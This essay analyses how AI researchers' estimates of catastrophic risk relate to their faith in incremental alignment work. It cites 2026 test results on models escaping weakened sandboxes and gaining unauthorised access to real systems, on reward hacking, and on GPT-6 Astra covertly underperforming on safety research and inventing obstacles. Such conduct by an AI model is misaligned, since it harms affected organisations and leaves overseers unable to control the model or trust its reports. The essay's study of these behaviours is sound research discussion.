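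His view of policy also changed, for partly separate reasons. In 2023 he spoke in favour of international governance at the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. He now has little hope for it, because politicians have lost interest and dangerous AI will probably spread anyway, given openly available models and China's progress in making chips. He would even like AI systems to improve their successors faster, although Hubinger fears that a misaligned model could corrupt this process.

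Dalrymple's estimate has since fallen again, to under 5% from between 70% and 80% in 2022, according to the introduction to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*. An AI model wrote that introduction and noted its own conflict of interest in presenting a thesis that flatters it. Much of Dalrymple's evidence comes from long conversations with AI models, and he admits he can't transfer it to anyone else. In their earlier dialogue, Gabriel Alfour objected that models regularly lie to him and that spending a lot of time with an unreliable source distorts judgement. Dalrymple accepted that models often try to deceive their users. His case is better evidence of how the two beliefs are connected than of how large the risk is.

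Alex Turner's estimate also fell sharply. He told Shapira that in late 2021 he put the chance of doom at 80–85% if anyone developed AGI. In early 2022 he met Quintin Pope, another researcher at Oregon State University, whose drafts persuaded him that the usual argument that alignment is difficult contained real confusions. Turner then helped pioneer steering vectors, which change a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity, and worked on safety at Google DeepMind. He now praises the technical progress, but wouldn't call the way companies are building AI safe, and thinks they are going too fast. He resigned over Google's contract with the Pentagon, which he said lacked binding restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Better alignment methods would do little about that danger or the one that worries Casper.

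The blogger Liam Robins moved in the other direction. In *My P(doom) is 17.42%. Here's Why* (2026), he reported that his estimate had risen from 3.38% to 17.42% in just over a year, partly because he had become less confident that greater intelligence brings greater moral goodness. This was partly a change in his philosophical views, but he also pointed out that AI systems had become more intelligent and still did things they admitted were wrong, such as hacking into other people's databases and sending each other messages that human overseers couldn't see. He called this fairly weak evidence. At around the same time, Dalrymple had become more confident of a similar idea about intelligence and goodness.

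If α is unchanged, one bit of alignment progress is worth 7.9 percentage points under Robins's new estimate, up from 1.7. But if he now thinks that models are less inclined to be good, he might also expect each unit of work to achieve less. We can't tell from his p(doom) which effect is larger.

In September 2026, Amodei called for slower progress, having changed his mind about whether engineering is enough. One of the two reasons he gave was that AI had sped up drastically since that summer. Two months later he proposed legislation, which Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) summarises. The law would require companies to assess the risks before training an advanced model, and independent evaluators would work inside them with access similar to an employee's. It might also impose a wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model could help build its successor.

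Amodei still believes that AI can be built safely, and says that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks to improve the model's security and alignment. In his second essay, Amodei writes that the danger of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. Incremental engineering can help with training a model and seeing inside it, but holding it back also requires a decision by the company or a rule that forces the company to act.

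### Doubts about the work itself

Some people doubt that incremental alignment work helps, yet don't expect doom. In late 2025, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind assumed in an online discussion that Richard Ngo, formerly of OpenAI, must have a high p(doom), because Ngo was so sceptical of engineering approaches to alignment. Ngo answered that his p(doom) was below 50%.

Shah found this combination strange. He argued that if the chance of success is near the middle of a logistic curve, many things should improve it. He could think of a few exceptions. Someone might have a bimodal credence, such as 70% on being almost certainly fine and 30% on being almost certainly doomed. Someone else might believe that people can't tell which measures are improvements, or that we are near the bottom of the curve today but have plenty of time to do the necessary science. He doubted that many people held such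 views.

Ngo's own reasons are closest to the worry that it's hard to tell improvements from mistakes. He thinks that engineering reduces the risk only if we get lucky, and that it can easily do harm, though he doesn't claim that everyone will die unless we understand intelligence from first principles. He wasn't sure whether training on human feedback, testing models and almost all governance work were good, bad or neutral on balance. He thought the only reliably good fields were interpretability that tries to explain how models work and the basic theory of agents. Shah agreed that any part of the field might make things worse, but thought that engineering as a whole substantially reduces the risk.

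Suppose a project has a 55% chance of lowering p(doom) by one percentage point and a 45% chance of raising it by one. The expected reduction is only 0.1 points, whether p(doom) is 10% or 90%. Someone who sees most projects this way will have little enthusiasm for them, whatever their p(doom). *What just happened?* (2026) similarly argues that no widely used definition of alignment research makes the field robustly good for the world.

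A participant in another discussion thought most current alignment work was useless. They said this had little to do with their other beliefs about AI, because most work in any field is useless. They expected more good to come from explaining the danger to people and from tools that help governments and companies cooperate. But even if nine alignment projects in ten achieve nothing, the average project may be worthwhile. If the tenth lowers p(doom) by one percentage point, the average reduction is 0.1 points per project. Gowers thought a reduction of that size was worth pursuing, even though he was unsure how worried he ought to be.

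Leopold Aschenbrenner criticised the alignment field because he wanted more from it. In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), he counted about 300 alignment researchers in the world and roughly 300 times as many people working on AI capabilities. He thought many of the alignment researchers were doing theory that had little to do with real models, and most of the rest were doing loosely related work or improving techniques that would predictably fail on superhuman systems. He was not a doomer and thought the problem could be solved. If he was right that barely anyone was working on the central difficulty, one more researcher working on it might achieve far more than the average alignment researcher.

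### One cause for both beliefs

People with high estimates of catastrophic risk often doubt that incremental engineering helps, most likely because the two views have common causes. Someone who thinks alignment is easy and mistakes can be corrected will have a low p(doom) and trust incremental methods, while someone who thinks alignment is hard and the first serious mistake will be fatal will have a high p(doom) and distrust them. In a group of only these two kinds of people, a person's p(doom) would predict their view of incremental work almost perfectly without causing it.

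The explanation implies that a person's p(doom) can change for other reasons without affecting their view of engineering. This is roughly what happened at MIRI, where the public's reaction to ChatGPT slightly improved the outlook but did nothing to restore hope in alignment research. If governments agreed to ban superintelligence and everyone believed them, Yudkowsky's p(doom) might fall a lot, but he would have no new reason to trust current alignment methods. But when Dalrymple changed his mind about how hard alignment itself is, both his estimate and his view of training changed.

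A person who thinks alignment is hard but expects to be able to correct mistakes may see both a substantial risk and a great deal of useful work to do. Jan Leike told Transformer that Anthropic can improve its safeguards step by step along with its models, although he also said that researchers are still doing alignment "on easy mode" because models aren't really superhuman yet. Greenblatt expects many methods to stop working once models are far beyond human ability. But he thinks the risk depends heavily on how hard people try, and that it could fall to 7% with political will for international coordination and large investments in safety.

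Some people base their risk estimates on their view of alignment research. John Wentworth wrote in *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024) that much of his relative optimism had come from the hope that alignment would become a mature science and progress much faster. He had given up that hope. He thought most researchers were choosing problems because they were easy, like someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there. Ngo suggested that many LessWrong users have a high p(doom) largely because they share his doubts about incremental approaches. This is reasonable, because an ordinary p(doom) includes a forecast of what future alignment work will achieve.

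Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, was the only person Ngo could think of who disagreed with him on both points, with a p(doom) above 50% and more faith in incremental measures. Kokotajlo had told Ngo that replacing the chief executive of one AI company could change his own p(doom) by ten percentage points or more. His example concerns leadership, not engineering, but it shows that someone can think doom is likely and still expect a single change to make a large difference.

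### Who speaks in public, and why

We chose the ten people in the table because they have expressed both beliefs in public, so we can't use them to estimate how common each combination is. Their views can only disprove the claim that a person's p(doom) determines their view of incremental work. Large changes of mind probably also get more attention than small ones, so a fall from 45% to 6% is more likely to be reported than a fall from 12% to 10%.

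Some of these people also have something to gain from what they say. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* argues that Amodei is under pressure to think the risk manageable, and the same pressure presumably affects other people who work at AI companies. One essayist, who can't see how the risk of extinction could be below 25% on the present course, knew of nobody at a leading company with a p(doom) above 50%. The essayist argued that pessimists rarely reach powerful positions at these companies. But agarriga points out that people who work on a problem also have an incentive to make it seem bigger, because that makes them feel important and keeps their jobs secure. The Hindustan Times reports that other critics suspect the companies issue warnings partly to advertise how powerful their products are.

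Published estimates can also be inconsistent. Dalrymple's started at 40–50% in one account and between 70% and 80% in another, perhaps because the accounts refer to different dates or outcomes. Max Harms of MIRI dislikes comparing such figures and would rather people discussed the ideas, since outsiders know almost nothing about the experiences and assumptions behind someone else's number.

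## What measurements of AI systems show about incremental work

We can check some of what these researchers disagree about, because companies and outside testers now measure how often AI models misbehave. During 2026, behaviour improved a great deal on several tests but hardly changed on others, and at least one new problem appeared. It is less obvious how these results should affect a person's p(doom).

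### A weakened sandbox

A sandbox is a closed computing environment where a program can run without affecting anything outside it. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox and gave its models more than 1,800 scenarios, most of which they could solve only by escaping. Anthropic counted how often a model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

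Anthropic also ran a similar test called Siren, with more than 1,700 scenarios. The tasks were routine, but something useful lay just outside the sandbox. According to Exame's *A Anthropic tentou fazer o Claude quebrar as regras* (2026), the company counted attempts to reach this material separately from misuse of it.

| Model | Used outside credentials or files in the weakened sandbox | Misused outside material in Siren |
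|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 39% | 25.8% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 21% | 12.7% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Opus 5.5 | 3.3% | 0.6–1.6% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% | 0.6–1.6% |

The table compares different models, rather than one model before and after a single change, so it doesn't isolate the effect of alignment work. But ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026) reports that Anthropic had added training meant to keep models from breaking rules when they work on their own. Oscar O'Rahilly, who co-led the work on Siren, said this could be a main reason for the improvement. Adding material to existing training stages is typical incremental engineering.

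Recent Claude models still looked outside the sandbox, or tried to reach something there, in 21–32% of the Siren scenarios. When their instructions described the sandbox and its rules, this fell to about 2% or less. Clear instructions therefore cut the rate at least tenfold, and the rate in the weakened sandbox fell by a similar factor between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2. (Instructions don't always work. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI September 2026* (2026) reports that agents sometimes ignore an instruction not to cheat even while referring to it in their reasoning.)

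### Better on one test and worse on another

In December 2026 the safety startup Gray Swan launched its Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 kinds of test measures reward hacking, in which a model gets a good score without really doing the task. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that rates across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The rate was 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes as the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2.

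These large differences between models on sale at the same time suggest that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. A company that does badly on one hazard may still do well on another. Two other Google models, for example, were the best at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found less sign of progress. It gave models cybersecurity tasks with set limits and counted a run as cheating if the model went outside those limits or broke the rules. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, over 475 runs each. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. UK AISI treats its figures as lower bounds because the AI monitor that reviewed the runs may have missed some cheating. The Decoder's *Every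 frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that the institute attributes much of the variation in cheating to the details of training, including alignment training, and not just to capability.

Even a perfect score for one model may be weak evidence about the next. Kunvar Thaman's *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found exploit rates of 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 13.9% for a DeepSeek model. Anthropic later built Mythos 5, which broke the rules in 39% of the sandbox scenarios. The two tests differ too much to show that Anthropic's models got worse, but nobody could have predicted the later result from the earlier one.

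OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes a test of whether a model given a difficult or impossible task will go beyond the target it has permission to work on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time when it ran without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra did so 0% of the time. The LessWrong post *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra could pass many of OpenAI's published safety tests without being better aligned than Sol.

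In November 2026, OpenAI published *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*. Employees using Astra for safety research had seen it abandon working solutions and report obstacles that didn't exist. One employee made no progress for days on a project about AI sabotage, then moved quickly after switching to other models. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes OpenAI's investigation in *OpenAI 自曝 GPT-6 Astra 异常行为*. Researchers wrote pairs of coding tasks that differed only in their names, comments and documentation, so that one task looked like safety research and the other like research on making AI more capable. Astra completed about 10% of the graded items under the safety framing and about 16% under the capabilities framing. Sol showed essentially no gap.

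Astra's gap was close to zero at the start of reinforcement learning and grew to six points as training continued. It was still five points after OpenAI excluded the runs in which Astra openly refused, and fell to 0.75 points only when OpenAI also excluded every run with even a brief ethical doubt in its reasoning. OpenAI considers excessive caution the simplest explanation and found no evidence that Astra was strategically obstructing safety research. Soares, quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, thinks a surprise like this means that developers have no idea what is going on inside the model and should back off.

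The problem could reduce the effect of alignment work itself. Completing 10% of the items instead of 16% is 38% less work. If AI did half of the alignment field's work and had the same shortfall throughout, the field would get about 19% less done. There may be an ordinary fix, though, because the gap disappeared when OpenAI took the finished model and subtracted the changes that one training dataset had produced. The researchers could not establish the exact cause.

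### Why bits on a test are not bits of survival

The fall from 39% to 3.1% in the weakened sandbox looks large when measured in bits. If we count a scenario as a success when the model leaves the outside material alone, the odds of success were 61 to 39, or 1.56, for Mythos 5 and 96.9 to 3.1, or 31.3, for Mythos 5.2. The odds rose twentyfold, which is about 4.3 bits.

The test's odds compare the scenarios in which one model behaved well with those in which it didn't. Survival is a single outcome that depends on many models, most of which nobody has built yet, and on what companies and governments do with them. If the bits gained on the test were bits of survival, they would lower a p(doom) of 20% to 1.2%, and one of 99% to 83%.

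Even a small failure rate also makes at least one failure likely over many scenarios. At 3.1% per scenario, a model would have a 96% chance of failing at least once in 100 independent scenarios. For Mythos 5 the chance would be practically 100%, so the 4.3-bit improvement lowers it by only about four percentage points. Nearly all such failures are harmless, but if any one of them could be fatal, lowering the chance of at least one failure to 1% would take a failure rate of 0.01% per scenario, or another 8.3 bits. In TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, Gray Swan similarly wants cheating rates very close to 0%, because agents have opportunities to cheat many times a day.

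The damage from each failure can also grow. *Overview*, hugobowne's summary of the safety document for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's models went from taking destructive actions 25% of the time to 0.8% in two generations. Yet hugobowne notes in *Section 4a* that Anthropic called that model both its best aligned so far and probably its greatest alignment-related risk, since a more capable model can do more harm when it misbehaves. Mowshowitz adds in *Claude Mythos* that people will give such a model more important work and supervise it less. If failures become 31 times rarer but each does 50 times as much damage, the expected damage rises by about 60%.

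Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so good results are weaker evidence of how they behave elsewhere. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) complains that Anthropic has hardly estimated how much this changes its models' behaviour.

The 4.3 bits may still reduce the risk. Suppose each bit on the test corresponds to a hundredth of a bit of survival. A p(doom) of 50% would then fall by about 0.7 percentage points, seven times the reduction Gowers had in mind, and a p(doom) of 99% would fall by 0.03 points. At that rate, improvements like this one would be worthwhile but would not make AI acceptably safe. According to Transformer, the computer scientist Stuart Russell has said that companies need to make their systems millions of times safer to match the risks people accept from nuclear reactors. A millionfold improvement is about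 20 bits of survival.

### The first critical try

Much of the disagreement about how far incremental work reduces catastrophic risk concerns the first critical try, the first time anyone runs an AI that is able to take over. If that system's alignment fails, people can't correct the failure afterwards, whereas every earlier test involves a system they can still switch off.

People who expect few gains to carry over think this difference matters more than any similarity. An AI with a real chance to take power faces a choice that no earlier model had, and nobody can give it that chance as an experiment. Amodei expects problems to be especially likely when systems become more powerful than humans, because the range of things they could do, including deceiving people, then expands radically.

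Paul Christiano agrees that we have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he rejects the claim that we can't learn how to do so from earlier experiments and failures. He thinks Yudkowsky often conflates the two claims. Researchers can, for example, deliberately build a model with a known fault and check whether their methods find and remove it. In a passage quoted by Transformer, Hubinger writes that such models let researchers try a method, see how it fails and improve it. Researchers can also practise supervising a strong model with a weaker one, since people will later be the weaker supervisors. Greenblatt said that the basic versions of this had worked better than he expected, although researchers had put less effort into it than he had hoped. Earlier AI systems might also strengthen computer security and other defences, so that an AI would need to be more capable to take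 over.

If progress is as smooth as Garriga-Alonso expects, there may be no first critical try. But smooth progress doesn't guarantee that gains last. If the critical try is ten model generations away and each generation keeps 90% of the bits won on the previous one, the 4.3 bits would shrink to 1.5. If each generation kept only half, they would shrink to 0.004.

In that last case, today's improvement is worth almost nothing by the critical try, but continued work still helps. If researchers gained another 4.3 bits in every generation, they would reach the critical try with about 4.3 bits, nearly all from the last few generations. Someone who thinks gains fade quickly therefore has a reason to want alignment teams that can respond quickly to new models, and to want those teams to have time to work just before the critical try.

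### Aviation and space probes

Aviation became safe because people could correct their many mistakes. After two Comet jet airliners broke up in flight in 1954, investigators recovered wreckage, tested another Comet's fuselage in a water tank until it burst, and traced the failures to metal fatigue. Everyone on board the two aircraft had died, but manufacturers could change their designs, and later passengers were safer.

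Engineers who build space probes get fewer chances. They can test the parts on the ground, but they can't rehearse the whole journey or bring a probe back for repair. In 1999 NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software produced figures in imperial units and another expected metric ones. NASA had reached Mars successfully two years earlier, but that experience didn't prevent the mistake. Difficult first attempts do sometimes work. In 1976 both of NASA's Viking probes landed safely on Mars, where the agency had never tried to land before. Unlike NASA, which could build another probe, humanity could not recover from losing control of AI for good.

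The number of trials limits how confident we can be that a failure rate is low. If n independent trials produce no failures, we can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below roughly 3/n. A million flights without a crash put the rate below about three in a million. Ten successful missions are still compatible with a failure rate of 26%. If OpenAI's result of 0% came from 100 runs, say, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

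This calculation only works if the next trial is like the earlier ones. For everyday misbehaviour, alignment researchers can run thousands of scenarios and retrain the model after each failure, so their position is similar to that of engineers in aviation. But there have been no trials so far of an AI that is able to take over.

### Lowering a risk and learning about it

In 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 used outside credentials or files about half as often as Mythos 5 in the sandbox test. Yet Anthropic had raised its rating of its models' risk that year from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity tests.

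Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. Anthropic found three of the cases by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but missed the fourth. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a separate test in which UK AISI deliberately allowed internet access and Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in 9 of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations.

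The models had the same tendencies before anyone discovered these incidents, so the discovery did not make them more dangerous. Likewise, a good test result may show that the risk was always lower than people thought, without reducing it.

Suppose for simplicity that we survive if and only if alignment is tractable, and that a test gives a result that is twice as likely if alignment is tractable as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, this result doubles the odds of survival, whatever they were before, so it provides one bit of evidence. For someone with a p(doom) of 20%, the odds go from 4:1 to 8:1, and p(doom) falls to 11%. For someone at 99%, they go from 1:99 to 2:99, and p(doom) falls to 98%.

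A bit of real progress would change both estimates by the same amounts, so we can't tell from a fall in someone's p(doom) whether the world has become safer. Unlike real progress, a test can also come out badly. Suppose a good result has an 80% chance if alignment is tractable and a 40% chance if it isn't. If p(doom) starts at 20%, there is a 72% chance of a good result, which lowers it to 11%, and a 28% chance of a bad one, which raises it to 43%. The probability-weighted average is still 20%. The test reduces the risk only if someone acts on it, for example by delaying a launch after a bad result.

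When p(doom) falls, people deciding whether to fund more alignment work need to know why. If alignment turned out to be easy, less risk is left for further work to remove. But if p(doom) fell because a new training method worked, improving that method may lower it again.

The sandbox result is probably nowhere near twice as likely if alignment is tractable as it is if alignment is intractable. Anthropic trained its models not to break rules like these, and that training might well reduce the behaviour even if nobody can align a superintelligence. Suppose the chance of seeing the improvement was 95% if alignment is tractable and 90% if it isn't. A p(doom) of 20% should then fall only to 19%, and one of 99% by about a twentieth of a percentage point. So even a large improvement in how today's models behave can be weak evidence about later ones.

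Several good results may also have one cause. Ten independent results, each twice as likely if alignment is tractable as if it isn't, would lower a p(doom) of 99% to 9%. If all ten came from the same extra training, they might be little more evidence than one result, just as safeguards with a shared weakness can give little more protection than one safeguard.

### Results that would favour each side

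Developers often describe a new model's risk by how it differs from the previous model. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz worries that this makes each small change easy to dismiss, and he asks what biological or cybersecurity results would have changed Anthropic's mind. It would help if people on both sides of the dispute about the first critical try said in advance what results would change their minds. The table lists some measurements that could count for or against each side's position.

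| What to measure | Result that suggests gains carry over | Result that suggests they don't |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour that developers did not train for | It improves along with the behaviour they did train for | It stays the same or gets worse |
| A much more capable successor | It keeps earlier gains with little extra work | Old failures return or new kinds appear |
| Weaker models supervising stronger ones | They still catch most mistakes as the gap widens | They miss more and more |
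| Further reinforcement learning | Good behaviour survives it | Good behaviour wears away |
| Incidents in ordinary use | They become rarer as test scores improve | They don't |
| Researchers' predictions about the next model | They foresee most of its failures | The failures surprise them |

The results from 2026 are mixed. Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5 at finding security flaws but did no worse in the weakened sandbox, which suggests that at least this alignment gain can persist as capability increases. Astra did unexpectedly poor work on safety research, and the problem grew during reinforcement learning.

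Anyone who thinks we can learn nothing from present-day models about the first critical try should disregard bad results as well as good ones. Soares evidently thinks bad results matter. He can consistently give them more weight than good ones, because if developers train away visible misbehaviour whether or not alignment is tractable, we should expect good behaviour either way, and a failure is more informative. But a failure can raise his estimate of the risk only if its absence would have lowered it at least slightly. For someone at 99% to reach even odds, the evidence would have to be about 100 times as likely if alignment is tractable as if it isn't, and it is hard to imagine getting such strong evidence from tests on models that people can still switch off.
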